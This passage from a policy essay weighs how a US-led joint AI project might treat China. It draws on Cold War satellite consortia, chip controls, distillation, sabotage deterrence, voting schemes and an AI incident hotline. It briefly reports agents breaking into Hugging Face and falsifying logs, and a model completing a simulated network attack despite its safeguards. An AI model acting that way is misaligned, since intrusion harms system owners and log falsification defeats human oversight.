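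The choice of cases adds another bias. BeiDou and Tiangong are familiar because they succeeded, while an excluded power that gave up or never tried leaves little to study. Three cases chosen this way are not enough to estimate how likely the next rival is to grow. They do show that an excluded power can build a large system, and that failing to attract foreign members is weak evidence that it hasn't built one.

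## Whether a rival AI project would stay as small as Intersputnik did

In their March 2025 proposal, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat proves several states can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. They also argue that the United States and its allies would both gain more from a joint AI project than from a purely American one. Weighted votes could leave the United States in charge while giving its allies real influence. A few allies could agree quickly by signing interim terms and postponing the hardest questions. The founders could also steer the technology, as Washington did when it chose geostationary satellites over the medium-altitude ones AT&T was developing.

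In their proposal, MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that an international AI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is a better model than CERN (the European physics laboratory) or the Manhattan Project (which built the first atomic bombs). They also do not settle who would belong, how the members would share the benefits, or how the members would enforce their promises if one got far ahead of the rest.

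MacAskill and Hadshar also describe how AI differs from satellites. By their figures, the AI market is worth over $600 billion, against about $23 billion for satellite communications. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments did much of the early work on satellites. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI, because nobody can currently replace the chip manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan or the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. AI also has more important military uses, including intelligence analysis, cyberattacks, drone control and weapons research. MacAskill and Hadshar treat these uses mainly as an obstacle to sharing technology among members, but the same uses also give a power outside the project more to fear.

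### An argument for leaving China out

MacAskill and Hadshar write that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but that a small group would negotiate faster and share information more easily. They suggest starting with a few founders and perhaps admitting others later with less access, but they do not argue for excluding China.

But they treat Intersputnik's small size as a sign of Intelsat's success, and someone who wanted to leave China out could reason as follows:

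- The founders of an AI project would start with a wide lead over China.
- A rival that starts well behind stays small.
- A small rival does little harm.

If all three claims hold, the founders would lose little by leaving China out. Even setting AI aside, Intersputnik is weak support for the second claim because, as MacAskill and Hadshar themselves note, the Soviet Union had little incentive to build an international system.

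### The American lead in months

Most estimates of the gap give the age of the American model that the best Chinese model now matches. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran nine tests on DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, in cyber security, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills, and published the results in July 2026 in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

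Some of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. If a company publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Most Chinese AI companies publish the weights of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs private.

| Test | Models that trail | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
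| General index, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Nine tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Cyber tasks, 2025 | Open-weight models | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tasks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

The AISI estimate is based on two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In the second, models attempted an attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

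AISI warns against drawing conclusions about skills other than cyber. Its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The estimate also does not show how far GLM-5.2 was from the best model available in June 2026, or when an open-weight model will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April, those two American models had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen.

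This distinction mattered in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed them in cyberattacks. In the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

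The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and probably six, but added that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index and Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models, scored 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by 8 points on average since January 2026. The gap in points has hardly changed, although the gap in months looks much shorter. Faster American progress would explain this, because the same distance would take less time to cover. But the comparison is rough, since the first figure is for one pair of models and the second is an average for open-weight models, not Chinese ones.

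Release dates add another error. Models come out weeks or months apart, so the gap looks longer or shorter depending on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just below it or just above it. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, therefore prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results. American companies also often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead.

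By late November 2026 the gap may have widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested a lag of up to nine months. It reported that the best public American model scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese model 47, though a recent change in the index's methods had slightly lowered the Chinese scores.

The Soviet Union reached geostationary orbit nine years after Intelsat. China is probably four to nine months behind in AI, so its position is much stronger than Moscow's was.

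### Chips and export controls

The American lead in computing power is much wider. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese competitors, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

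Based on how models have improved with more computing power, the institute thinks a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. If every fourfold increase adds the same amount to the lead, each adds about 6.5 months.

The lead could grow if the present difference in chip production continues. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. If the computing power in use came to match that ratio, the same rule would give a lead of

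13 × log 50 / log 16 ≈ 18 months.

This stretches the rule well beyond the evidence for it, and China also obtains chips that it does not make.

Shortages of chipmaking machines and memory limit China's production of AI chips. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have kept ASML from selling China the most advanced machines. China also cannot make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need, and American rules have banned sales of this memory to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026.

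Chinese companies therefore rely heavily on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026 they bought over a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just below the legal limits. In one case, smugglers moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. But the largest source is computers rented in other countries, mostly Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model there and fly home with it.

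Enforcement appears to reduce China's access to computing power. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In the autumn of 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Zhipu then postponed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips.

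RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls of this kind hinder AI development without blocking it completely, and that they affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A government could still collect enough chips for one large project by taking them from other projects. China might therefore keep pace in building one excellent model while falling behind in how many copies it can run.

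The chip supply gives a joint project's founders the kind of material control that rockets once gave the United States, but Washington has to share that control with the Netherlands and Taiwan. Export controls on chips could also push China to make its own, as American launch restrictions encouraged Europe to build Ariane. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, Beijing told its companies to hold off buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. DeepSeek is now moving to Huawei's chips.

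### Customers without a network

Intersputnik's low prices could not make up for its small network. An AI model, like a navigation signal, needs nobody at the other end.

Low prices have therefore attracted customers to Chinese models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, says that the San Francisco company Polsia's AI bill fell from $1 million a month to $100,000 after it moved most of its work to a model from MiniMax. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have also adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are increasingly winning customers worldwide on price.

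Businessweek also had seven models build the same imaginary online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, but the work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. The Chinese models were far cheaper than the best American one, but OpenAI's budget model did the job for $4.35. Polsia's founder said he would use Anthropic if cost did not matter.

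Size still brings some advantages in AI. Training a model, like building a satellite, costs the same however many people use it. Customers also provide revenue and data for the next model, and may build their software around the one they already use. But a company can change models much more easily than a country could replace an earth station.

Published weights make a Chinese rival even harder to contain. Intersputnik's members always depended on Soviet satellites for service, but a company that has downloaded a model needs only computers to run it, and the developer can't cut off its access or change its copy. The founders of a joint project could exclude China and still find Chinese models in use in their own countries. Governments could ban these models, and the Trump administration might, but Businessweek expects American companies to dislike a ban.

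Free models attract users more easily than they earn money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A Chinese project might therefore need state money for chips, as Intersputnik needed Soviet money for satellites. But it would have a large home market. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, and would presumably keep nearly all of them if every foreign customer left. An AI rival could therefore be small in computing power but, unlike Intersputnik, have a great many users.

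### Copying the leader

Chinese companies also learn directly from American models, which may explain much of the difference between their actual lag and the 13 months that their computing power would predict. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. This takes less computing power than letting a model find solutions by trial and error, which now uses over half of American companies' computing resources, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

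The article describes how DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Copying a foreign company's best model takes far more data. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages from its models in five months.

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation saves Chinese companies about 6.5 months, half the expected lag, though ChinaTalk admits the evidence is scarce. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is larger, because a follower can also buy old training materials cheaply, read about methods that have already worked and steal secrets. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan agreed that the copying was serious but said it did not fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation can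 improve a model only so much. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft.

The founders could therefore influence how far behind a rival falls. Anthropic claims that its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. A joint project could go further by offering its best models only to members. If distillation is the main reason the gap is so small, this might widen it towards 13 months.

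This may also matter if a joint project moves more slowly than private companies. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back each model for six more months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have six months less progress to copy, so the gap might change little. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. The present gap reflects both, so it is a poor guide to how large the gap would be if a joint project cut China off. The Soviet satellite program depended much less on Intelsat, so shutting Moscow out would have done little to slow it.

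### Harm from a rival that is behind

A model can do serious damage without being the best in the world. Kimi K3 was well behind the American leaders, yet it completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. Such attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46.

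Open weights extend the danger beyond the state that sponsors the project. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. UK AISI therefore treats the American lead as time for defenders to prepare. A lead of four to seven months may be enough to repair many software flaws, but it would help little against a threat with no quick defence.

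A rival that is behind may also take more risks. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out, and a state outside the project would not have to follow its safety rules. If the rival lost control of a dangerous system, the consequences could easily reach the project's members. The danger also exists outside China. According to El Financiero, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some kind of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI behaved unpredictably.

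A lag of a few months may matter little to armed forces, which often take years to adopt a new technology. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, has found that researchers linked to China's army and defence industry do much of the work on distillation methods designed to escape detection. If models copied this way are good enough to sort intelligence or guide drones, they can do harm even when a better American model exists.

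Having less computing power still limits what the rival can do. If two countries had equally good and efficient models, the one with 16 times the computing power could run 16 times as many copies. That would be a great advantage in scientific research or in searching software for flaws, where more work produces more results. It would matter less when a single successful attack is enough.

### When a lead could become decisive

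A short lead could become much more valuable if AI systems take over AI research. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its systems begin to make its research ten times faster. Before the follower reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in

7 × 10 = 70 months

at the old pace. The follower can then speed up too, but it will be almost six years of ordinary progress behind. Such a lead might allow the leader to break the follower's defences or develop weapons it could not match.

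The result depends a lot on how much research speeds up. If it only doubled in speed, the seven months would be worth 14 months of research at the old speed. Experiments need computing power as well as ideas, so a large increase in the number of artificial researchers might produce a much smaller increase in progress. The leader would also need time to turn its discoveries into equipment, and the follower could steal or copy them during that time.

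Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they stop both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The range is plausible given the figures for computing power, but Anthropic would profit if cheaper competitors fell behind. A lead of that length also does not guarantee lasting dominance, because the leader would have to gain a decisive advantage before the follower caught up.

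If such an advantage is possible, exclusion becomes more attractive to the founders and more frightening to China. The Soviet Union lost some prestige and a little television business when Intelsat succeeded. A country that expected a joint AI project to leave it defenceless would have a much stronger reason to stop the project.

### Theft and purchase

China would have options besides building its own systems more slowly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage, distillation and efforts to obtain more computing power among China's main responses to export controls.

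If China stole a model's weights, it could immediately use the result of an expensive training run. A Soviet spy who had stolen the plans for an Intelsat satellite would still have needed a factory to build it and a rocket to launch it. A stolen model needs chips to run on and soon becomes outdated, but the thief could also use it to train or improve other models.

A joint project would probably be harder to protect than a national one, because more governments, employees and data centres would hold its secrets. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that limiting membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would reduce this problem. That limit would also leave out the Netherlands and Taiwan, which the project's chip supply depends on.

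China could also buy access without becoming an owner, as the Soviet Union did with Intelsat's satellites. When American companies refuse to serve Chinese customers, resellers provide access through foreign addresses. ChinaTalk reports that some of these resellers also sell their customers' questions and the models' answers as training data. Selling an AI service to a rival is therefore riskier than selling it a telephone circuit, because each answer can help the buyer build a substitute.

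### The threat of sabotage

The excluded power could also threaten to wreck the project. This threat could deter any state from trying to dominate AI, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work. A state that controlled it alone might be able to overpower every other state, and a state that lost control of it might endanger them all. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would not wait for that state to finish building it. They could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Large data centres are difficult to hide and protect. A government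 that understood this would expect its rivals to stop a rush for dominance, so it would have less reason to begin one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the AI powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

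The comparison with nuclear weapons has serious weaknesses. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, and a rival may not know when that will be. American companies already keep models to themselves for months, and a sudden improvement in software might leave no outward sign. A government could act too late, or sabotage a project that was never close to success.

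Sabotage may also only delay the target's project. The target would keep its researchers and probably copies of its weights, and could continue in better protected or more widely scattered data centres. Supporters of the argument can answer that repeated delays would prevent a decisive lead. But a government that expected repeated attacks would have good reason to hide its work, which would make its rivals more nervous.

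The threat may not be credible either. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would risk war between nuclear powers. A secret cyberattack is less dangerous, so the threat of one is more believable, but a project could also survive it more easily. Even a moderate chance of losing a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars might still make a government prefer to negotiate, provided that restraint would protect it from attack.

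An attack on a joint project would harm several governments, which might discourage an open strike, and data centres in different countries would be harder to disable together. But China would also face a larger alliance. It would have more reason to act early if it thought the members meant to use the project against it, so its decision would depend partly on what the founders let it inspect and what they promised to share.

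## Terms a joint AI project could offer a power outside it

The Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat in 1964. It later used Intelsat's satellites without a vote in the organization, and it helped write the rules of Inmarsat. Throughout, Soviet satellites shared the radio spectrum with other countries' satellites under ITU rules. The founders of a joint AI project could offer China a version of any of these arrangements.

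| Design | What China would get | Nearest case in space |
|---|---|---|
| Closed club of allies | Only what it could buy or copy | International Space Station, without China |
| Club with a second tier | Access to the service, but little say | Soviet use of Intelsat in the 1980s |
| United States and China as founders | Votes, technology and a share of the profits | Inmarsat |
| Separate projects with common limits | Its own project, and the right to inspect the American one | ITU rules on frequencies |

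### A closed club of allies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for an allied lead in AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its own supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them, and use the resulting AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its opponents would eventually see that they were better off accepting this bargain than competing.

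Besides being easier to negotiate, a closed club could use a long lead to make AI safer. A project that is a year ahead can spend six months testing a model and still be first, but its leaders may feel they can't take that time if they are only a month ahead. The lead would have to be much longer than the present four to nine months, which depends on the chip controls working well.

The main objection is that a club that openly seeks superiority gives China a strong reason to race, steal or sabotage before the club succeeds. Amodei's bargain would be most attractive to China once it had already lost, by which time its chance to prevent that loss would have passed.

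Allies might also get less than they expected. MacAskill and Hadshar report that Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, but that American export rules kept the organisation from much of what the military knew about satellites. AI has more military uses than satellites do, so an ally could pay a founder's share and get access to the technology that is closer to a customer's.

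### A club with a second tier

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving a few founding members full access to the technology and a larger group limited access. They do not say which tier China would belong to, but they argue that benefits may have to reach countries outside the project, especially those with nuclear weapons, to keep its members from becoming overwhelmingly dominant.

In January 2025, the American government issued a rule that sorted the world's countries into three tiers for licensing AI computing power, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries could buy limited amounts, and China, in the lowest tier, could buy almost none. The Trump administration dropped the rule.

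A second tier would give China useful access without requiring the founders to share control. The Soviet Union accepted a similar status in Intelsat for years because it could buy circuits when it needed them and still rely on its own satellites. The arrangement did not stop it from building more. China would probably also accept the access and keep its own project, so a second tier might ease the rivalry a little but would not end it.

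The founders could instead share results, such as new medicines or a fixed part of the revenue, to avoid the risk of distillation. These would help China without teaching it how to build the system, but they would do little to reassure a government that feared the system's military uses.

American policy is moving away from giving China even this much access. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies the computing power of more than about 760 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

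The founders could promise China a better position later, as Intelsat's founders promised Europe a new agreement. But Europe could count on the American lead shrinking. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade in AI if its dominance grew over time. China would then negotiate from a weaker position than at the start, so it might reasonably doubt a promise that depended on the founders' goodwill.

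### The United States and China as founders

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, describes an institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. The proposal leaves aside whether this is politically feasible. In practice, a worldwide ban would have little effect unless both the United States and China joined.

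Only this design could remove the rival altogether, as happened when the International Space Station absorbed Russia's planned successor to Mir. Inmarsat also shows that two hostile powers could jointly own a useful system and accept weighted voting in it.

Unlike Russia when it joined the space station, however, China is not short of money. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to catch up has less reason to give up its own project. Inmarsat also took about seven years to get from the first expert panel to a treaty in force, while the best AI models may be out of date within months.

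The main objection is that either founder could learn what it needed and leave. It could take a copy of the model, whereas a state that left Intersputnik received compensation for its share of the equipment but could not take a copy of a satellite. The founders could try to prevent this by dividing the weights between data centres in both countries, so that neither could run the model alone. But researchers would still go home with what they had learned, and the division would let either government shut the project down.

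### Separate projects with common limits

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to be disastrous, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. Because the parties would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and check how they were used. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect rivals to deter each other by threatening sabotage, also favour some inspection but would allow more competition.

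Under this design the two countries would not have to share models, divide profits or agree on a voting formula. The satellite record is somewhat encouraging, because American and Soviet satellites used overlapping frequencies for decades under ITU rules even though the two governments disagreed about who should own a global network.

But those rules were easier to check, because a satellite that transmits on the wrong frequency causes noise in other people's receivers, and those people notice. Inspectors would have to look for a forbidden training run, since it causes no such disturbance outside the data centre.

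They would need to begin with a reliable count of chips, which does not exist for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but claims confidence only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million by the end of 2025. If the true total were 2.8 million and an inventory missed only 5% of it, the missing chips would come to

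2,800,000 × 0.05 = 140,000.

That is more than the roughly 100,000 chips in the Colossus data centre when the American company xAI opened it in 2024. An agreement could make the count more accurate by letting China keep any smuggled chips it declares, but American officials would dislike rewarding those who bought them.

Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit on computing power. If researchers learn to build the same model with a tenth as much, the limit would allow models that once needed ten times the permitted computing power. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each reduction.

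### Votes by computing power

Intelsat based its votes on telephone traffic, and an AI project might base them on computing power. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, in China. Suppose a project's members are the United States, China and eighteen others, and those eighteen hold the remaining 18%.

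Under a 40% cap, the United States would give up 72 − 40 = 32 points. Intelsat's rule of 1973 divided such an excess equally among the other members. China would then have

10 + 32/19 ≈ 11.7%.

The founders could instead divide the excess in proportion to the votes that the others already held. China has 10 of the 28 points outside the United States, so it would have

10 + 32 × 10/28 ≈ 21.4%.

| Rule | United States | China | Eighteen others |
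|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| One state, one vote | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 40% cap, excess divided equally | 40% | 11.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% cap, excess divided in proportion | 40% | 21.4% | 38.6% |

Capping the largest member therefore helps China only slightly, unless the rule for redistributing the excess also favours large members. If the excess is divided equally, most of what the United States gives up goes to countries that are probably its allies.

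The influence these votes give a member depends on the majority required. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, the United States could pass any decision alone under the first rule. Intelsat's 1964 rule required 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, so the United States would need partners under it. China's 10 votes would not be enough, but the eighteen others could provide the 12.5 votes without China.

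With the 40% cap and a two-thirds majority, the United States could block any decision alone. If the eighteen members other than the United States and China had equal shares, China would need the support of nine of them to block a decision when the excess over the cap was divided equally, and six when it was divided in proportion. Under one state one vote, each power would need six allies. The United States would find them much more easily in a project made up mainly of its partners, so equal votes would help China only if the membership were much wider.

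The United States would readily accept votes allocated by computing power, and it accepted a 40% cap in Intelsat once it expected its lead to shrink. It would almost certainly reject equal votes in a worldwide body. China would find votes allocated by computing power hard to accept, because it would have about a seventh of the American vote. That is far better than the Soviet Union's position in Intelsat (0.5% against 61%) but far worse than the Soviet position in Inmarsat (14% against 23%). The version of the cap that gives China 21.4% comes closest to Inmarsat.

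Both might accept weighted votes for ordinary business if each also had a veto over a short list of decisions, such as military use and the release of model weights. The drawback would be deadlock on the questions the project most needed to settle.

The two governments would also have to agree on how to measure computing power, and the choice could triple China's vote. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner and puts Chinese companies' share of the world's total at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted by location and put China's share of large computing clusters at 15%. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their computing power abroad. The votes for those rented chips would go to countries such as Malaysia under a count by location, or to China under a count by use. China would have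 to admit having smuggled chips to get credit for them, and Epoch AI thinks they may be a third of China's total.

Basing votes on computing power would also give the largest member some power over its rival's votes. The United States can reduce the number of chips that reach China, whereas it could not reduce the number of telephone calls from Moscow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of computing power will grow from about 11% to 15% by 2031, and stricter export controls could prevent that. Such a rule would reward every member for buying more chips, even though the project is meant to slow a race. Fixed votes, renegotiated every few years, would avoid both problems.

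### An equivalent of the hot line

A channel for warnings about AI incidents would be as narrow in scope as the hot line between Washington and Moscow. Neither side would have to join the other's project or agree about votes, chips or who was ahead.

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The company first has to notice and tell the American government, which then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. If it is, American officials tell Chinese specialists which network the agent entered and how to recognise and block the agent. The Chinese side confirms what it finds, and both governments can avoid treating an accident as an attack.

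Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also need a common threshold and some technical staff. He thought unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought a threat to nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

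An AI version of the hot line would be harder to operate because, unlike the original, it would depend on governments knowing what private companies were doing. A government could not warn others about an incident that its own companies had not yet discovered, and AI agents may conceal what they do. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their actions.

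A useful warning may also reveal what a model can do or which software flaw it used. Triolo thought the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how it protected such information. A government could also deceive the other side by launching an attack and then using the channel to call it an accident. Accurate past warnings would make a false one more believable, so neither side could rely on the channel alone.

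The hot line's use of two satellite systems would also be worth copying. An AI incident might disable the ordinary networks that would carry the warning, so the channel should have a second route that runs on different software.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up such a channel, an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said then that one aim was to keep the most powerful models from non-state groups. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed.

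Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, the two countries' AI dialogue would cover both risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and the two sides would set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the arrangement the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing said it respected the American wording but continued to use the term "artificial intelligence". InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House text did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

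These questions were still open two months later. On 16 November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the channel was not yet working and that the two governments still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. Shortly before, Bessent had said in a speech that he also expected the countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. This would be another narrow technical link and need not involve sharing the models, although a detailed test for a dangerous skill can show others how to develop it.

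Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi only as saying that AI should remain under human control, so the specific promise rests on an American official's account. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a breakthrough. The leaders expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

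Common limits look much less likely than a warning channel. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. China speaks more warmly of international rules, and its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But supporting UN-led governance is much easier for China than letting American inspectors into its data centres.

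### Pax Silica and WAICO

The United States and China are also gathering partners separately. The American group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 and aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its first members included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) says its purpose is to reduce dependence on China, while the State Department has said it does not mean to isolate any one country. The Netherlands, Germany and the European Commission joined in June 2026. The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* puts the membership at 24.

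On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine of these partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) commits them to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology and to set up working groups. VOA reports that they will also work together against theft and smuggling. The Netherlands did not sign, although its chipmaking machines are among the group's most important means of control. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

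Pax Silica resembles a bloc in its choice of members and its concern with China, but it is closer to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated limits on technology sales to communist countries, than to Intelsat. It owns no models or data centres, and its members have no vote on what American companies build. A joint project could still draw its founders from Pax Silica, which already includes many of the countries the project would need. But the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) does not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

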